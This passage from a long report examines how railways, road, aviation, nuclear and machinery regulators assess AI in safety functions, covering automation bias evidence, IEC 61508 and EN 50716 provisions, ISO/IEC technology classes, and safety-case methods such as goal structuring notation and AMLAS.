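With a warning system, the driver is responsible for safety. Engineers still have to verify that the device can't interfere with the brakes or the signalling, and that false alarms are rare enough for drivers to keep taking warnings seriously. They also need to know how drivers behave once used to the device. Shubinsky and colleagues report that prototypes of automatic train operation are still man-machine systems, which nobody can fully trust to protect the train without an operator. They suggest sending the operating driver the original camera picture while the computer on the locomotive makes its own decision about whether the track is clear. The driver can then check the computer's decision against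 the picture.

In aviation, the crew is also responsible, but Pai's detector for No Entry signs still has to meet a safety target even though it only warns the pilots. An advisory system can therefore have a reliability requirement when the safety analysis relies on its advice.

Predictive maintenance seems even more harmless, since the AI only predicts which part is likely to fail soon. Even IEC 61508 accepts that AI can support fault forecasting and maintenance "in a very efficient way" (quoted in Braband and Schäbe). The plant operator remains responsible for the condition of the equipment. Assessors need to check whether the operator has changed the maintenance schedule because of the AI.

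The pressure transmitter from the beginning shows why. With 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour and one test a year, it was within SIL 2. If staff keep testing every year and also replace parts that the AI flags, a fault that the AI misses leaves the plant where it was before. Suppose the operator instead trusts the forecasts and tests only every five years:

5 × 10⁻⁷ × 43,800 / 2 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²

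That is only SIL 1. To stay in SIL 2, the operator would have to show how many faults the AI finds between tests, which would make the AI part of the proof of safety.

In medicine, a doctor normally makes the diagnosis and the AI provides a second opinion. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the EU's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight, but leaves open how to divide responsibility when a diagnosis made with AI harms a patient. A hospital therefore needs evidence of how the doctor and the AI perform together, as well as how accurate the AI is on its own.

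When AI drafts code or safety documents, the engineers who sign them and the assessor who examines them remain responsible. They can review, test or formally verify the code just as they would a colleague's. A hazard list is harder to check because the dangerous mistake is an omission. If the AI omits the hazard of a passenger's coat getting caught in a door, reviewers see nothing wrong with the entries that are there. It would be safer for them to write their own list first and then use the AI's to look for gaps. The tools used to train a network may also need assessment, since Braband and Schäbe note that they can be relevant to safety.

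### A robot that inspects trains

A maintenance project at the German railway company Deutsche Bahn shows that even an apparently modest use of AI can require a structured safety argument. Walter and Hegemann (2024) describe the project, ARGO, in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, a white paper from the European research programme IAM4Rail. Qualified workers currently inspect high-speed trains by eye after the trains have travelled a set distance. ARGO is meant to automate part of this work with a robot that drives under the train and photographs it with five cameras.

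Finding cracks, tears and dents in the pictures is the difficult step. Since most pictures show no defect, the developers can't collect enough examples of damage to train a network in the usual way. They plan to use anomaly detection instead. The network learns what undamaged parts look like, and a picture gets a higher score the more it differs from them. A torn electrical connection, for instance, received a high score.

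If the robot takes over an inspection and misses a crack, the train goes back into service with the crack, even though the robot never brakes a train or sets a signal. The safety department therefore regards the robot as comparable to equipment on the train, a "discrete train sensor" that checks safety-relevant parts at fixed intervals. Walter and Hegemann conclude from this that requirements for the robot's conventional software should follow the railway software standard EN 50716, with a SIL and an independent assessor.

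Under Regulation 402/2013, which covers railway risk in Europe, a company can show that such a change is acceptable in three ways: by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with one that has proved itself in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. ARGO's developers found no code of practice that covered the AI adequately, and they knew of no comparable system that replaces the inspector. A Finnish scanner looks for loose bolts and broken springs, and a Swiss measuring train uses AI to find defects in rails, but both only assist people, and neither has proved reliable enough to replace manual inspection entirely. The developers were therefore left with estimating the risk explicitly.

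The team draws the resulting argument as a tree. A safety goal at the top branches into smaller and smaller claims, and each branch ends in a measure that the supplier has to demonstrate. Separate trees cover topics such as image quality, labelling, artificial training images and monitoring in service.

One measure is a shadow experiment, in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains over the same period. Inspection by the robot has to be at least as safe as inspection by the worker. Walter and Hegemann admit that it is unclear how to count the results. For example, the robot might miss one defect but find another that the worker missed. They suggest that the two might cancel out only if both defects affect functions with the same SIL. There are also no good figures for how many defects workers miss.

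If workers still carried out the full inspection and the robot only pointed out places for a second look, much of this argument would be unnecessary, but the railway would save much less time.

### Do people catch the errors?

The assisting role depends on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contrary evidence. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook problems that the system hasn't flagged. Complacency, a gradual loss of vigilance when a system usually works, contributes to the oversights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors well before current AI.

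Wrong advice is easier to study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. This table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

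| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The figures therefore show how strongly wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this harms patients.

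Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that didn't exist, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy.

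In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

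For a train driver, the more dangerous error is a missing warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied missing warnings with 48 drivers in a simulated, partly automated car. Each driver met six hazards that the system failed to detect, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and no alarm sounded. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds. The results table covers 218 of the 288 events, and the driver never took over in 32 of those 218, about 15%. Drivers did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

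These drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand, so they knew the system could fail. Ordinary drivers might do worse after months without a failure. However, nobody drove the same route by hand for comparison, and some of the 32 events might have ended badly even without automation.

Wang and colleagues also tested displays on the windscreen. Boxes around detected objects improved drivers' reported awareness of the situation. Adding the car's planned path raised their trust by about 21 points compared with no display, even though the system was failing to detect hazards. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over.

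The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from AI instead of a person.

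Radiologists can also find what the AI overlooks. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI. They were right in 76, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. The count excludes cases in which most of them accepted a wrong answer, but it shows that experts keep looking when searching the image is their whole job. A train driver has to watch an almost always empty track for hours, which is much closer to the monitoring tasks that people do badly.

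### A car that nobody stopped

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at nearly 75 miles per hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. Its BlueCruise system was controlling the steering, accelerator and brakes, and the driver's job was to watch the road. The Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane, and the Honda's driver died. According to AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, the Ford's driver was looking for a charging station, and investigators found no evidence that he or the system tried to brake or swerve.

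The US National Transportation Safety Board named drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor in this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the Ford's system for detecting inattentive drivers missed glances away from the road. Ford pointed out that the investigators found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

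If Ford is right, the system did what it was designed to do, and its safety depended on a driver who wasn't looking. The board's vice chair added that some of these systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles, which manufacturers tell drivers only in the owner's manual. BlueCruise drives the car, whereas a train driver who only gets warnings still has to work the controls and may stay more alert. But once an automatic system also controls the train's speed, the driver is in much the same position as the man in the Ford.

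### Illustration: an assistant that makes the train less safe

Suppose a driver without an assistant misses one hazard in 1,000, and an assistant misses one in 100. The driver always brakes after a warning. If the driver stays as alert as before and the two miss hazards independently, both have to miss the same one:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that the driver has come to rely on the warnings and misses 20% of hazards when there is none:

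1/100 × 20/100 = 2/1,000

This is twice as bad as having no assistant. The two are equally bad when the driver misses 10% of the hazards that the assistant doesn't warn about.

The table adds an assistant that is ten times better and one that has failed without anyone noticing:

| Assistant | Hazards missed, alert driver | Hazards missed, reliant driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
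| Misses 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Gives no warnings at all | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |

If the driver stays alert, the train is as safe as it was without the assistant even when the assistant stops working, so nobody needs to prove how good the assistant is. If the driver relies on the assistant, the risk is proportional to the assistant's miss rate. The better assistant still makes the train five times safer than the driver alone, but someone has to prove that it misses only one hazard in 1,000 and that staff will notice if it fails.

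The starting figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and real figures for train drivers are scarce. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) presents 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn in a simulator when they saw a coloured cube on or near the track. The data include reaction times but not the number of cubes the drivers missed. The paper also cites an analysis of accident records, which suggests that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% in all conditions. These figures aren't miss rates, because a driver may see an obstacle and still be unable to stop in time.

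### What the restriction costs

Those low percentages point to the biggest drawback of letting AI only advise. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, people spotted a person on the track at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. The train in the earlier examples needs 450 metres to stop. An AI system with better sensors might detect the person in time, but waiting for the driver to confirm the danger before braking removes most of that advantage.

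An AI that only gives advice can still prevent harm. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* looked back at 3,902 emergency scans and found 24 brain bleeds that the AI flagged and the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist had found 16 of them but missed the other eight. The radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, so it isn't certain they would have acted on all 24.

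People sometimes gain little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases are very different from work on a hospital ward, but on this task the physicians with access to the model missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

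Giving the AI more authority doesn't always help, though. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines what would happen if AI cleared some mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. The AI would have cleared 85,220 examinations, which included 223 cancers. Radiologists had caught 141 of these and missed the other 82. The remaining examinations included 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If having fewer images to read helped them find half of those, the programme would still miss 108 more cancers than before. Having radiologists read every mammogram takes much more time, but here it protects patients.

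The restriction also means that a railway must keep a driver on every train. That may be worth the cost on a line with level crossings and track workers. It makes less sense where the driver's main remaining task would be to supervise a system that detects hazards earlier than any person can.

### When an adviser has become a safety function

The usage levels in ISO/IEC's technical report and the AI levels of EASA, the European aviation safety agency, sort uses of AI partly by its authority, but people can come to depend on an adviser without anyone changing its official role. An assessor should suspect that this has happened if any of the following is true:

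- The risk would be higher with a silently failed assistant than with none. In the illustration, this is the case for the reliant driver.
- The person can't check the advice in time. If the AI warns of someone 500 metres ahead and the driver can see only 240, the driver either obeys or waits until it is too late.
- The operator has removed another protection since the AI arrived, for example by raising the speed limit, testing valves less often or dropping an inspection.
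- The safety case takes credit for the AI, perhaps by counting its warnings as part of the required risk reduction.
- The design needs a further device to keep the person attentive. That device then needs evidence of its own, as the crash in San Antonio shows.
- Staff almost never disagree with the AI, even when somebody feeds it errors on purpose.

Engineers can test some of this before the assistant enters service by showing drivers hazards for which it gives no warning and counting how many they miss. By the 3/n rule, if drivers miss none of 30 independent hazards, engineers can be 95% confident that drivers miss at most 10%, the break-even point in the illustration. Showing that they still miss at most one in 1,000 would take 3,000 hazards without a miss. The drivers should already have worked with the assistant for months, since reliance takes time to develop, and ideally they shouldn't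 know when a test is coming.

If drivers fail the test, the railway can change the job so that they have to search the track themselves, for instance by asking for their judgement before showing them the AI's. Or it can accept that the train depends on the assistant, which then needs a SIL and a proof of safety to match.

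## What standards and regulators accept

If a railway wants AI to decide when a train brakes, an assessor has to accept the proof of safety. Assessors rely largely on standards, because following a recognised standard is the usual way to show that a product meets the law. According to the IET, a British company can argue from first principles where no standard fits the technology, but should be cautious if a failure could be severe. The maker then has to persuade the assessor of every step, so most makers begin by checking what the existing standards allow.

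### One line in IEC 61508

The "not recommended" grade for AI from SIL 2 upward comes from a table of architecture design techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 (Part 3). In the 2010 edition, the entry is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", and its grade at SIL 1 is neutral.

Many engineers read this line as applying to all AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, presents it as advice against using AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) goes further and describes the standard as practically forbidding AI in many critical infrastructures.

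Part 7 of the standard's first edition (IEC, 2000) explains that the standard is referring to AI that forecasts and corrects faults while the equipment is running. Engineers might derive the AI's rules directly from the specification and check them against it. One of the entry's two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules written by people. The neighbouring entries are also about coping with faults. In "graceful degradation", a system drops less important functions to keep the vital ones running, and in "dynamic reconfiguration", it moves work from a broken part to a working one.

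A network that looks for people in camera images does a different job, because it doesn't correct faults in the system. The objection also seems to be more about the correction than the AI. A note in the entry refers to a warning that safety systems should normally discard faulty data instead of repairing them, since only some errors can be repaired properly. For example, if a train receives a damaged speed reading, treating the reading as missing is safer than letting a program guess the speed.

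A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended", but has to justify the choice during safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor.

This narrower reading is of limited help to the maker of an obstacle detector. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't work for software whose internal structure nobody can analyse. They mostly do work for software based on written rules, which the table entry was meant to cover. The entry therefore discourages a kind of AI that engineers could largely verify, while a neural network has difficulty meeting the rest of the standard.

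Part 7 also sets conditions for trusting software based on its service record. The software must have run for at least a year with an unchanged specification, in a known pattern of use and without a safety-related failure. IEC asks for 300 runs to show a failure rate below one in 100 with 95% confidence, and 690,000 runs to show a rate below one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. Both figures follow from the formula ln(1/δ)/n, which gives the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without failure, at a confidence of 1 − δ. But a good record is rarely sufficient by itself, and a trained detector has no complete specification that could stay unchanged.

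Some other standards do exclude AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, by the consultancy Kenexis, quotes a condition in IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508. Engineers who use certain general-purpose controllers for safety must configure them so that the system "does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". The two terms also appear next to each other in the older list, which suggests that the condition was aimed at programs that repair or rearrange themselves. An assessor at a chemical plant will probably still apply the condition literally.

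### The third edition

A third edition of IEC 61508 is due to replace the 2010 edition. The final vote on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. The new Part 1 clarifies how the standard applies to AI but leaves most of the detail to other documents.

In *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body BSI reproduces the scope proposed for Part 1 in an earlier draft. That scope sorts software into three technology classes. The standard would apply to class I as it stands, and to class II with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft offers no such route for class III.

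According to a note in the draft, a SIL can apply to hardware running software of any class. A maker could therefore claim SIL 3 for a computer running a class III network, even though nobody has shown that the network's answers are right. A customer who sees "SIL 3" on the box might easily assume that the rating covers those answers too.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The three classes come from the technical report TR 5469, which ISO/IEC published in January 2024. Ladkin notes that the report is purely informative and sets no requirements for makers, but that courts still treat such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

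The report first considers how AI could affect a safety function and distinguishes six usage levels:

- A1: AI is part of the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically, like an obstacle detector that triggers the brakes.
- A2: AI is part of the system but can't make those decisions. For example, it might look for signs that a camera is failing.
- B1 and B2: Engineers use AI only during development. Automated decisions are possible at B1 but not at B2.
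- C: AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A learned speed controller might drive so close to the limit that the train protection system has to intervene more often.
- D: AI is outside the safety function, and the design separates the two well enough that the AI can't affect safety.

The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the AI is safe. They can develop and check class I AI under existing functional safety standards. Class II AI also needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III AI, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

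| | Levels A1 to C | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Evidence under existing functional safety standards | Evidence that the AI can't affect the safety function |
| Class II | The same, plus additional methods and acceptance criteria suited to the use | As above |
| Class III | No known set of methods is sufficient | As above |

For class II, engineers divide the work into three stages: collecting data, deriving knowledge from them, and producing outputs. At each stage, they list the properties they need, choose methods to achieve them, and decide what result is good enough. For the obstacle detector, they might set a minimum number of snow scenes in the first stage, check in the second that repeated training gives similar networks, and in the third limit the share of people the detector misses.

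The class depends partly on how well people understand the task. ISO/IEC considers it possible to show that a system is compatible with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs. For example, engineers can check a network's estimates of brake disc temperature against the physics of heating. They have no comparable equation for recognizing a person in a camera image, so the obstacle detector belongs in class II or class III.

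Deciding between these two classes is difficult. KAN objects that the classification depends only on compliance with existing or future standards and ignores the features of the technology. A maker must know the class to find out what evidence is needed, but the class depends on what evidence is available. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a detector and still put it in different classes, only one of which offers a route to approval.

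Ladkin objects instead to the report's division of AI into a model, which contains what the system has learned, and a conventional algorithm that consults the model. He shows that this division doesn't fit adaptive flight control. In NASA's experiments, which began in the 1990s, a neural network changed the commands that moved an aircraft's control surfaces or set its engine thrust, and it kept learning during the flight. The learned part therefore acted on the aircraft directly, without a conventional algorithm consulting it. This gap is serious for aircraft of that kind, but it matters less for an obstacle detector with frozen weights, because another program consults the detector before applying the brakes.

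### A specification still in draft

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Makers will be able to claim conformity with the requirements, which they can't do with the report. Engineers will still need IEC 61508 or their industry's equivalent, because ISO and IEC intend Part 1 for use alongside existing functional safety standards.

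Part 3 is a committee draft. Its comment round closed on 11 April 2026 according to ISO/IEC, or 10 April according to the IEC. After comments, a technical specification normally needs a further vote before publication. According to BSI, a joint working group of experts on AI and functional safety is writing the series.

The specification covers the same main uses as the report, but it now counts AI that helps to verify a safety function as a development tool. This would include the AI agents that write formal proofs.

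The proposed IEC 61508 refers makers of class II systems to a specification that isn't finished. Until it is, which will take a few years, makers and assessors have to agree on the additional requirements themselves.

### Rail

EN 50129 determines the form of the railway safety case, and EN 50716 covers software development. EN 50716 has a table of architecture techniques with an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which clearly includes neural networks. The standard neither recommends nor discourages these techniques for software below SIL 1, but grades them "not recommended" for software at SIL 1 or above.

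A draft amendment from April 2026, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* partly reproduces, would leave these grades unchanged. The railway committee considers work on AI standards too immature to justify less restrictive rules. The amendment adds guidance and clarifies that the table concerns software that runs in service. The table wouldn't apply directly to support tools, so the "not recommended" grade wouldn't cover using AI to draft code or suggest test cases. Developers would have to record the version of the AI tool and consider how to reproduce its results years later, when a cloud service may have changed or closed.

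The draft also describes what a trained safety function would require. Developers would have to write the conventional software for the model and the training to the SIL of the function. They would also need additional techniques to ensure the integrity of the training process and the trained result. The committee lists four problems that it isn't confident anyone can solve with existing methods or those under development:

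- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying the trained software
- confirming that it has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and the network's lack of causal understanding.

On the second problem, the committee writes that nobody can analyse the structure of trained software, so static analysis (examining a program without running it) can't supplement the tests. That claim is too sweeping, because formal verification has proved useful properties of small collision-avoidance networks with numerical inputs. The claim is much closer to the truth for a large network that detects people in images.

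EN 50128, the older rail software standard, highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but this recommendation is for programs that people develop from a written specification, such as the software on Paris Métro line 14.

### Road vehicles

The car industry accepts AI in safety functions. ISO 26262 covers broken hardware and faulty software, and ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour in systems that have no fault. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both approaches to AI. The maker derives safety requirements for the trained component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, examines the data and the remaining errors, and presents an assurance argument similar to a safety case. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at its higher integrity levels, but a maker can comply without it.

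Approval authorities also test what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. If another vehicle cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than:

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the speed difference in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second adds time for the short delay before the car reaches that deceleration. For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the result is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation also requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses slowly in front of it.

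These rules apply whether the car recognises the pedestrian with a neural network or by other means. They don't need to define a person in pixels, because the tester can put a pedestrian dummy on the road. A few track tests can't show that the car rarely fails to detect a pedestrian, so the authority also examines the maker's hazard analysis and safety management.

### Aviation

EASA sorts AI by how much authority it has. At level 1, it assists a person by presenting information (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. At level 3, the AI decides and acts largely by itself, and at level 3B the person can't override it. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. On this scale, an obstacle detector on a driverless train would be at level 3.

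The usual V-shaped development process leads from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the network and checking the result, making the process W-shaped. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applicants must provide measurable limits on how much worse the network performs on new inputs, verify the network against its requirements, and show that it is stable throughout its operating domain.

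A simple way to calculate the first of these uses a set of n independent test cases that played no part in training. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than:

√(ln(20)/(2n))

For 10,000 cases, this gives 1.2 percentage points. That may be good enough for a system that only advises, but it exceeds the error allowance of a SIL 2 function limited to one failure in 100 demands. Sharper formulas exist for rare errors, but they reduce to the 3/n rule.

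In aviation, a system's design assurance level (DAL) determines how rigorously it must be developed. Levels range from E, for failures that don't affect safety, to A, for failures that could cause a crash. Researchers have shown that machine learning can be compatible with existing development rules up to DAL C for a few uses, including recognizing runway signs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that standard methods are insufficient above DAL C.

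Formal verification already counts as evidence for conventional aircraft software under DO-333. For neural networks, one review found that proofs, monitoring in operation and protective architectures each satisfy only some of the certification objectives. Collision-avoidance networks with a correction table come about as close as any trained component has to replacing tests with a proof, because checking every listed input can serve as exhaustive verification against the requirements.

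An industry standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to provide an accepted way to meet such objectives. It was still unpublished in August 2026.

### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It contains principles instead of binding requirements and doesn't rule AI out. The regulators want scrutiny to depend on how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. A program that sorts maintenance reports needs far less evidence than one that could delay a reactor shutdown.

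The regulators expect developers to begin with established nuclear engineering principles, such as several independent layers of protection. This favours designs in which conventional equipment keeps the reactor safe when the AI fails. The paper doesn't offer formal verification as a substitute for the safety case, though the industry has experience with it for conventional software. The references in Part 7 of IEC 61508 include a 1995 paper on the formal verification of a reactor protection system. IEC also describes how engineers can translate the program in a memory chip back into readable code and compare it with the original. This checks whether the installed program is the one that engineers verified, which is one of the gaps a proof leaves open.

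### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 2027. It permits machine learning in safety functions but requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. This assessment is required even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard, whereas manufacturers of many other machines can declare conformity without one.

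The regulation also restricts what such a system may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. For example, a robot may learn a faster path around a worker, but not to reduce the distance at which it must stop. The regulation sets no special failure rate for AI and doesn't require a formal proof.

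It isn't clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that developers train once and then freeze. Its behaviour evolved during training but no longer changes in the factory. A manufacturer of such a network would be wise to settle this with an assessment body before designing the product.

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to many industries and uses a broader idea of safety than IEC 61508. Under the Act as adopted, a part is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The learned speed controller on a train with ordinary train protection might therefore be a safety component, although it isn't a safety function under IEC 61508.

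An AI safety component is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it belongs to a product covered by certain EU laws and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk, including safety components in the operation of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep logs, allow human oversight, and ensure that it is accurate, robust and secure. The Act doesn't set a safety integrity level (SIL) for any of these duties, so meeting them doesn't show that a safety function is reliable enough.

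Most of these duties apply to trains, cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those products. The Act originally applied the duties directly to machinery, but machine builders objected to the overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The amended list of product laws shows which arrangement now applies to them.

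The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Machinery Regulation will have applied for about a year and a half by the later date.

### The sectors side by side

| Sector | May AI carry the safety function? | Main evidence | Credit for formal verification |
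|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Discouraged at every SIL, but not banned | Safety case, with additional evidence about data and training | Strong for written programs, no defined credit for trained ones |
| Road vehicles | Yes | Assurance argument, audit and vehicle tests | Recommended for critical software, never enough alone |
| Aviation | Guidance covers assistance and teamwork, with experience up to DAL C | Requirements, data, training and performance in the operating domain | Can replace some tests of written programs, partial for networks |
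| Nuclear | Not ruled out | Case by case, according to consequences and autonomy | Used for conventional software, no substitute for a safety case |
| Machinery | Yes, after outside assessment | Risk assessment and technical documentation | No special rule |

The differences partly reflect what each industry can do when AI fails. A railway already has signalling systems that meet SIL 4, so it gives up a lot by accepting weaker evidence. A car maker compares its system with human drivers, who have no SIL.

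### What authorities have approved

In December 2021, the German vehicle authority KBA approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157. In slow motorway traffic, initially at up to 60 kilometres per hour, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. Until then, people's safety depends on automated perception that no one is constantly checking. The KBA approved the lane-keeping system as part of a vehicle, including its sensors and backup steering and brakes, but did not separately certify the trained components as correct.

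American regulators have approved a trained system more directly in medicine. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that uses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) and 89.5% of the others.

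For IDx-DR, the regulator did assess the AI itself, using statistical evidence. But the approval is a poor precedent for an obstacle detector on a train. IDx-DR isn't a safety function in the sense of IEC 61508, and it missed about one case in eight, while even a SIL 1 function must fail on fewer than one demand in ten. A patient it misses can also be examined again later, but a person in front of a train has to be detected in time.

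The other transport examples are further from certifying a trained safety function. The work on runway signs shows that a development process can meet the rules for DAL C, but meeting them does not amount to approval to install the product in an airliner. NASA's adaptive controllers flew on test aircraft. In CLEARSY's railway study, the safety claim depends on the conventional controller that checks the network.

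Companies can also have their development process certified, for example under ISO 26262. Assessors then confirm that the company has suitable procedures for managing requirements, data and changes, but they may never test whether a particular network can recognise a child in a raincoat. To support the proof of safety for an obstacle detector, a certificate has to name the version of the trained network, its function and the operating domain in which the assessor accepted it.

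## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

A maker who wants to put the obstacle detector into service will have several kinds of evidence: test results, formal proofs about some of the programs, records of how people collected and labelled the images, and perhaps a proof of safety for a conventional safety controller. The safety case has to combine this evidence into one argument that the train is acceptably safe. It also has to show which parts of the argument no longer hold when something changes, because the network the assessor accepts this year is unlikely to still be running in five years.

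### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

The argument starts from a top claim, for example that the train is acceptably safe on a certain line at up to 120 kilometres per hour. Engineers divide this claim into sub-claims until they can support each one with evidence. In KAN's example, an electrical product is safe if the electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. Such steps often depend on assumptions that the safety case must state, for example that the current stays below a certain level.

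*Goal structuring notation* is a common way to draw such an argument. Rectangles contain the claims, called goals. Parallelograms show how the engineers divided a goal into smaller ones, ovals contain assumptions, and circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Lines connect each goal to its support, so a reader who learns that a test report is wrong can trace them up to the claims it affects.

A good safety case also records the reasons for doubting it, which specialists call *defeaters*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a picture of a crouching track worker whom the detector missed. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, for example because all the test images come from one summer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025)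 warns that safety cases often contain unstated assumptions, which lead to false confidence if nobody notices them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for describing each doubt and managing it as the system changes.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this kind of argument to trained components. In its six stages, engineers establish what the whole system needs from the component, turn this into requirements for the component, collect the data, train the network, verify it with data not used in training, and check it inside the complete system. For each stage, AMLAS provides a template for the argument and a list of the documents needed to fill it in.

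The content is hard to supply even with the template. KAN notes that AMLAS leaves open what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) cites a team that used AMLAS for a car's pedestrian emergency brake. The argument became huge even though the operating domain was very restricted, and it is unclear whether the argument is complete.

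### The target of the safe.trAIn project

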